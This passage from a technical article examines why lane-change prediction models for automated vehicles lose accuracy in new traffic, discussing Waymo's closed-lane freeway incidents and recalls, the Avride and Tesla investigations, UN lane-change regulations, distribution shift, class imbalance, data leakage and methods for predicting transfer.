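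Baniodeh and colleagues do not report testing in a city left out of training, so the gains from scale are not evidence that performance would transfer to a new city. The data came from cities including San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It included freeways, but the average speed was only 12.5 mph (20 km/h). If the cars averaged 60 mph on freeways, they could have spent at most about a fifth of their hours there, even if they stood still the rest of the time.

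Waymo has enough data to measure how much a model's performance drops when it is trained in one city and tested in another. Companies may well run such tests privately, but it is unclear whether any has published one comparable with the academic tests of transfer between freeways or countries.

### Entering new cities and freeways

Waymo makes a high-definition map of an area before sending its cars there, and the software uses the map as an input alongside the sensors. The car therefore has the road layout in advance, but the local drivers are still new to it. According to Paoletto, the next steps are trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads. The software is also trained in simulation, where it drives billions of miles, according to Waymo (2026).

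Waymo introduced freeway service as a separate step. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* dates the first public freeway rides to November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A year later, Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds Miami and Austin. The other ten of Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas had no freeway service.

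Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it comes from places that Waymo had already mapped and tested in, so it does not show how safely the cars would drive in a city where Waymo had done neither.

### Closed lanes

The most frequent failures on freeways involved a lane that should not have been available. The first two rows of the table come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which contains Waymo's account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The other two come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

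| Date in 2026 | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | 3 | Closed-lane incidents |

Waymo said that in the May cases its software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Only the second cause is a fault in the decision itself, and Waymo did not say how many cases each cause explains.

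Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles through a software update. The new version recognises roadworks better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in a work zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and made it easier for remote staff to help. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US-101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco and far from the stretch recorded in the NGSIM dataset. The next day, a Waymo car on another freeway tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended freeway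 rides everywhere.

A second recall covers 4,488 vehicles. By 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways instead. It says none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. The counts are not enough to tell whether the June update made such incidents rarer, because they don't account for how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

Better judgement of gaps would not have prevented these failures. A model that receives only gaps and speeds can rate a closed lane as ideal. In the earlier example of a car stuck behind a truck, if the left lane were closed and empty, MOBIL would still calculate a gain of about 2.1 m/s², and no new follower would have to brake. A map that still shows the lane as open can reinforce the error. Roadworks are also a distribution shift within a city the company already knows, so mapping and testing the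 city beforehand gives only partial protection.

### Lane changes into other traffic

Avride, another developer of automated vehicles, had failures closer to those that academic lane-change models are meant to prevent. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 crashes, most of them apparently in Dallas and the rest in Austin. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency cited cars that changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, and cars that failed to brake for slow or stopped vehicles. The record does not give the number of crashes of each type.

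The crashes happened even though every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. One of the crashes caused a minor injury. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because older versions of its software could change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance. MOBIL's braking limit is meant to rule out this kind of error. Avride says its incidents per mile driven have steadily fallen.

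Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so the person at the wheel has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars that have it. Reuters (2025) counted 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but these include red-light violations as well as lane violations.

The reports about lanes mostly concern road layout. *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ software under investigation for traffic safety violations* lists 18 complaints, two media reports and two reports from Tesla about cars that entered opposing lanes around a turn, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* adds complaints of cars going straight on from a turn-only lane. Many of these are allegations from drivers, and a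 failure rate can't be calculated without the distance driven.

Several of the Tesla red-light violations happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA said that Tesla had acted to fix the problem there. This matters for generalisation because, if the fix was specific to that junction, the same fault could remain at similar junctions elsewhere.

### Approval for limited conditions

Regulators can reduce the need to generalise by approving a system only for certain roads. California's order, for example, bars Waymo from freeways but lets it keep operating on city streets. To return to freeways, the company must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

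Many countries outside the US apply United Nations regulations, which also define where and how a car may change lanes. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that take over the driving on motorways, so an approved system never has to choose a lane at a city junction. The original 2020 version allowed only lane keeping, at up to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment permitted lane changes and raised the limit to 130 km/h.

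UN Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that leave the driver responsible. According to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*, it no longer confines lane-changing systems to motorways. It distinguishes between manoeuvres that the driver starts and those that the system starts. The text published by EUR-Lex requires the manufacturer to design the system to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre itself. Those rules differ between countries, so a car sold in several of them must handle differences such as whether it has to move back to the right after overtaking.

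The regulation has changed several times on whether the system may start a manoeuvre itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records an adopted proposal to allow such manoeuvres and another adopted amendment that removed references to them to avoid misinterpretation. The manoeuvres a car may perform therefore depend on which version of the regulation it was approved under.

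A UN working party has since adopted a further draft that extends both hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway had reservations because the extensions might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. Tesla's case illustrates the concern, because a responsible driver can prevent a wrong lane change only if there is time to stop it. Some of the incidents that NHTSA listed appeared to involve a change into an oncoming lane with little notice to the driver or opportunity to intervene.

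## Why accuracy falls in new traffic

Waymo's cars had trouble with roadworks in cities the company had already mapped. The experiments described earlier exposed models to many other kinds of change, and the loss of accuracy ranged from slight to almost total.

| Case | What changed | Measure | Loss | Retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edara and colleagues' decision tree | Freeway | Accuracy | About 5 points | No |
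| Kumar's predictor | Driver | Precision | 10 to 27 points (gap) | No |
| De Cristofaro and colleagues' transformer | Country, Germany to Hong Kong | Accuracy | 3.7 points (gap) | No |
| Demmler and colleagues' path predictor | Country, US to Germany | Path error | 0.71 to 1.78 m (gap) | No |
| Qiu and colleagues' model | Density, road, country, camera | Lane changes recognised | 96% to 7% | No |
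| The crash study's path predictor | City | Path error over 5 s | 10% larger | No |
| LaneGCN | Shape of the road | Scenes with a path off the road | 1% to 66% | No |
| Huang, Li and colleagues' policy | Simulated drivers to replayed ones | Episodes with a crash | 1–2% to 9% | No |
| DSiGAT | California to Germany | Macro F1 | Unknown | Yes |

The rows marked "gap" give a transfer gap. In the others, part of the loss may come from a harder test.

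### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be the model's inputs, which describe the traffic situation, and $y$ be what the driver does. Traffic in a new place can differ from the training traffic in three ways.

| What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Situations (covariate shift) | $P(x)$ changes, $P(y\mid x)$ does not | A model trained in rush hour meets free-flowing traffic |
| Rate of lane changes (label shift) | $P(y)$ changes, $P(x\mid y)$ does not | Lane changes look the same but are rarer |
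| Responses (concept shift) | $P(y\mid x)$ changes | With the same gaps and speeds, drivers in one country move right and those in another stay |

A new lane-change rate also changes $P(y\mid x)$, but it multiplies the odds of a lane change by the same factor in every situation, so the threshold adjustment described earlier can correct for it. A change in how drivers respond may multiply the odds by different factors in different situations.

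Most moves between places change the situations drivers meet, how they respond and how often they change lanes. Qiu and colleagues' models were moved from congested traffic in California to fast traffic in Germany, so their failure cannot be attributed to one kind of shift. Bahari and colleagues changed little except the road's shape, so LaneGCN's failures are good evidence that it has trouble with new situations. The comparison of Germany and Hong Kong used the same mix of lane changes and lane keeping in both places, so a different rate of lane changes cannot explain the gap, but situations and responses both could. Kumar's swap of drivers comes closest to isolating responses, though precision varied almost as much between two sets of data from the same driver. The merging model's small drop could be due to chance.

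Accuracy falls in new situations because a model learns $P(y\mid x)$ only where it has examples. Two networks that make the same predictions on every training case can still make different ones for a gap or speed absent from the training data. Demmler and colleagues' results from Germany and California suggest that more varied data can fix this.

### When the cause is missing from the inputs

Drivers' responses can appear to change because of something the model does not observe, such as the driver's route, a road sign or a local custom. If $u$ stands for this missing cause, the model learns an average over it:

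$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(y\mid x,u)\,P(u\mid x).$$

Even if drivers everywhere react to $x$ and $u$ in the same way, $P(y\mid x)$ differs in places where $u$ is more common.

Suppose that, given a certain gap before an exit, 90% of drivers who need the exit move right, and 5% of the others do. If 30% of drivers need the exit, about 31% will move right (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5%). At a quieter exit that only 5% of drivers need, about 9% will. If the gaps and speeds are identical at the two exits, a model that receives nothing else must give the same estimate at both. When such a model is trained at the first exit, adding layers can only bring its estimate closer to 31%, which is wrong at the quieter one. Training on equal amounts of data from both exits would give about 20%, which is wrong at both. A model that also received each driver's route could estimate 90% for drivers who need the exit and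 5% for the others, which would be correct at both exits.

Differences in local norms also reduce accuracy. On two-lane German motorways, Khelfa and colleagues found that cars moving back to the right had an average of 143 m to the vehicle ahead, compared with 59 m for cars pulling out to overtake. A Californian driver with 143 m of clear road has little reason to change lanes. When Khelfa and colleagues fitted MOBIL to the German data, overtaking required an acceleration gain of 1.56 m/s², while drivers moving back accepted a loss of 1.14 m/s². The second estimate is uncertain, but the difference is consistent with a keep-right rule.

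In the tests among replayed cars, the missing input was whether the car behind would yield.

There is less evidence of a missing cause in the German and Hong Kong data. A network trained on both datasets did as well in each place as the network trained only on data from that place. Either drivers responded similarly in both places, or the traffic differed enough for the network to distinguish them.

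Higher-capacity models are not reliably more accurate, even when the information they need is available. Shi and colleagues tested several models at exiD sites absent from training. When predicting three seconds ahead, gradient-boosted trees using conventional measurements such as time to collision reached a macro F1 of 0.78. Using raw trajectories, a bidirectional LSTM reached 0.69 and a transformer 0.65. Adding measurements of how gaps and risks changed over time raised the trees' score to 0.82. All these models were trained on other exiD sites, so we cannot tell from the scores which would lose the most accuracy in another country.

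### A different rate of lane changes

If a model catches a share $r$ of lane changes and raises false alarms in a share $f$ of the other moments, and lane changes make up a share $\pi$ of all moments, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose a model catches 90% of lane changes and raises false alarms in 5% of other moments. On balanced data, where half the moments are lane changes, its precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or 95%. If only 2% of moments are lane changes, 1,000 moments give 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, and precision falls to 27%. Accuracy still rises from 92.5% to 94.9%, because most moments are now lane keeping, which the model classifies correctly more often. A model that always predicted "keep lane" would have 98% accuracy.

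Real lane-change rates vary at least this much. In *The Importance of Balanced Data Sets* (2020), the vehicle in question later changes lanes in 2.6% of NGSIM samples and 8.2% of samples recorded from a test car. *Multi-scenario highway lane-change intention prediction* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 250 lane-keeping samples for each left change and each right change in highD at a one-second horizon, and 80 at three seconds. In exiD, the ratio falls from 8 to 2. The table applies the same imaginary model to each of these rates.

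| Data | Share of lane changes | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| highD, 1 s | 0.8% | 13% |
| highD, 3 s | 2.4% | 31% |
| NGSIM | 2.6% | 32% |
| Test car | 8.2% | 62% |
| exiD, highest share | 50% | 95% |

The 50% is probably partly due to how the researchers picked their samples, since even near a ramp few drivers spend half their time about to change lanes. It also depends on the horizon, because Kılınç and colleagues label a moment positive if a lane change follows within a set time. A three-second horizon therefore yields roughly three times as many positive moments as a one-second horizon.

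If 2% of cases are lane changes, the model would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.2% to reach 90% precision. *Teaching Vehicles to Anticipate* (2019) partly allows for how rare lane changes are in practice by setting its detection threshold to keep false alarms below 1%. With 90% of lane changes caught and a false-alarm rate of 1%, precision would be about 65%.

### Balanced tests

Many studies balance their data between lane changes and lane keeping. This is reasonable for training, but it gives the test a larger share of lane changes than real traffic has. *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* (2019) builds the balance into its formula for precision, $r/(r+f)$, where $r$ is the share of lane changes caught and $f$ is the share of lane-keeping moments misjudged as lane changes. This makes scores comparable between roads with different lane-change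 rates. However, the paper also describes precision as the likelihood that a predicted lane change will happen, which is true only if half of all moments are lane changes. The paper allowed its classifiers to misjudge 11% of lane-keeping moments. If such a classifier caught 90% of lane changes, the formula would give a precision of 89%, but on a road where 2% of moments are lane changes, only 14% of predicted lane changes would happen.

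Khelfa and colleagues measured the effect of balancing the data. With the natural mix, their neural network missed 22.8% of overtaking manoeuvres and misclassified 2.2% of lane keeping. With balanced data, the learned classifiers had error rates of roughly 10% on both, so they missed far fewer lane changes but produced more false alarms. At the natural rate of lane changes in the right lane, the original network's precision was about 86%, while a classifier with 10% errors of each kind would reach only 60%. MOBIL's total error in that lane rose from 9.9% to 24.9% with balanced data, so the choice of test data also affects how far this older rule appears to lag behind the learned classifiers.

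### Overlapping windows

Researchers usually cut each trajectory into many windows. If they then divide the windows at random, pieces of the same manoeuvre end up in both the training and test sets, a fault called leakage. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) explains it with recordings of brain activity in which each window shares half its data with the next, so a model tested this way has already seen much of the test data.

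*Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction of Connected Vehicles using CNN-LSTM Networks* (2020) illustrates how much training and test data can overlap. The study took 48,150 segments from the tracks of only 298 vehicles on US-101, about 162 per vehicle, and randomly assigned 70% to training. With that split, 91% of test segments have the segment immediately before or after them in the training set. Each segment includes five seconds of future movement, so if consecutive segments start a tenth of a second apart, as the counts suggest, they share nearly all of that movement.

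None of the lane-change studies described so far tested one model with both kinds of split. The best measurement comes from *Protocol before progress* (2026), which tested models that predict ships' paths, with and without the test ships in the training data. Including those ships greatly reduced the error of models given absolute positions, because they could memorise a ship's usual route. It helped models given only motion relative to the ship very little. By analogy, a lane-change model given lane numbers or positions along the road probably benefits more from leakage than one given gaps and relative speeds, and its score should fall further on a new road.

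Leakage also distorts transfer tests by inflating the score at the original site. Suppose a model scores 97% on leaked windows and would score 92% on unfamiliar vehicles at the same site. At a new site, a model trained there scores 88% and the transferred model scores 80%. The total drop is 17 points, of which 5 come from leakage, 4 from harder traffic and 8 from the transfer gap. Splitting by vehicle removes most of the leakage. Splitting by site, as Shi and colleagues did, also ensures that the model is tested on an unfamiliar road.

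### When does a lane change begin?

De Cristofaro and colleagues time a lane change at the moment the car's centre crosses the line, and their samples end at a random time up to four seconds before the crossing. Khelfa and colleagues saw sideways movement begin up to two seconds before the crossing. If the same holds in the German and Hong Kong data, as many as half of the lane-change samples include some sideways movement. Shi and colleagues count back from the start of this movement, so their model's input excludes it.

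The choice of inputs can decide how accurate a classifier appears. Two seconds before the crossing, Khelfa and colleagues' best single classifier missed more than a fifth of overtaking manoeuvres when it had only gaps and speed differences. When the inputs also included the car's own sideways speed and acceleration, their combined classifiers made almost no errors, and the researchers call the task trivial.

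Moments near the boundary between two labels are also hard to classify. Shou and colleagues point out that the last "keep lane" frames and the first "change" frames look nearly identical, so they leave a time gap between the two. This makes training easier, but if the test set has the same gap, it omits moments that a car on the road has to handle.

People also disagree about the labels. *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction* (2019) scored one set of human labels against another on a company's fleet recordings and found a precision of 0.85 to 0.95. On such data, the last few points of a model's accuracy may only reflect one annotator's labelling habits. If two datasets mark the start of a lane change differently, $P(y\mid x)$ changes when a model is moved from one to the other, even if drivers behave the same way in both.

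### No common benchmark

Huang and colleagues complain that the field has no shared baseline, which lets researchers overestimate their models. *Protocol before progress* partly addresses this by dividing each model's error by the error of a trivial constant-velocity predictor on the same test data. For lane changes, the trivial predictor could be "always keep lane".

Differences in class shares can reverse a comparison between datasets. At three seconds, Shi and colleagues' model is 99.2% accurate on highD and 87.6% on exiD. With the class shares given above, always predicting "keep lane" would be about 97.6% accurate on highD and 50% on exiD. The model therefore makes about a third as many errors as this baseline on highD and about a quarter as many on exiD, so it improves more on the baseline on exiD, even though its accuracy is lower there.

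### Predicting when a model will transfer

Westny and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would work in a new place by comparing their 24 datasets. Their network summarises each scene in 32 numbers. During training, it learns to reconstruct the observed movements and predict what comes next, so the numbers must retain information useful for both tasks. They then represented each dataset as a normal distribution in 32 dimensions and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much two distributions differ.

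Across all 552 pairs, this divergence had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the path error after transfer, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. Average speed alone reached 0.62 and was the most useful of the simple measures tested. The 0.81 partly reflects how difficult each new place is, because the researchers used the raw error there and some places are hard for every model.

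A second experiment avoids that problem by choosing one training dataset for each test dataset:

| Rule for choosing | Choice among the best three | Extra error compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest divergence | 83.3% | 21% |
| Closest average speed | 37.5% | 70% |
| Largest dataset | 20.8% | 243% |
| At random | 13.2% | 667% |

The results suggest that a dataset's size is a poor guide to how well it will transfer. They are less conclusive for motorways, because only six of the 24 datasets come from motorways, and only 30 of the 552 pairs consist of two motorway datasets. Five other datasets show pedestrians and closely resemble each other, so some of the choices were easy.

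On the map of motorway datasets, three German datasets overlap, while the two NGSIM freeways lie close to a Chinese dataset recorded largely in congestion. The state of the traffic therefore seems to matter more than the country. In a version of the network trained without exiD, the divergence for a model transferred to highD was 58 when it came from another German motorway, 214 from exiD and 5,230 from I-80. By this measure, Qiu and colleagues' transfer from I-80 to highD was unpromising.

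The method computes the 32 numbers from movements already observed, so it mainly detects new situations. The numbers could be almost identical for two places where drivers face the same scenes but then act differently. The method predicts errors in paths, and nobody has shown that it can rank lane-change classifiers.

### Three explanations and a way to separate them

Huang and colleagues mention three weaknesses that could each explain the losses: narrow data, models that do not capture causes, and drivers who behave differently in similar situations. The existing cases give some support to each. Demmler and colleagues' results point to narrow data. LaneGCN's failures on bent roads suggest that the model extended the car's past movement and gave too little weight to the road. Unpredictable drivers cannot explain those failures, because a simple lane-following rule stayed on every road.

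In Hong Kong, the German-trained network made 28 errors per 100 cases and the locally trained one made 24, so most of the errors have little to do with transfer. They may come from unpredictable drivers or from factors that neither network receives as input.

An experiment could separate the explanations by training the same model design on data from one distant site, from many distant sites, and from the test site on other days, with the same number of lane changes in each training set. Researchers would test all three versions on the same vehicles, using one labelling rule and the natural rate of lane changes. They would then repeat the comparison with extra inputs such as speed limits, lane closures and drivers' routes.

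| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Many distant sites do as well as the local site, and one does not | Narrow data |
| Both distant versions trail the local one until they get the extra inputs | A missing cause |
| Both still trail with the extra inputs, even in familiar situations | Misleading cues or different driving habits |
| All three do equally badly, with or without the extra inputs | Unpredictable drivers |

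A model may lose accuracy in new traffic because it relied on misleading cues or because drivers there have different habits. To tell which, researchers could change a suspect input, such as the lane number, while leaving the traffic unchanged. If the prediction flips, the model was relying on that input.

The German and Hong Kong recordings cover twelve sites filmed by the same company, which makes much of this possible now, although drone footage does not show drivers' routes. The test sets would have to be much larger. With 948 cases, the standard error of each transfer gap was about 2 points. Reducing it to half a point would take roughly 15,000 cases, 16 times as many.
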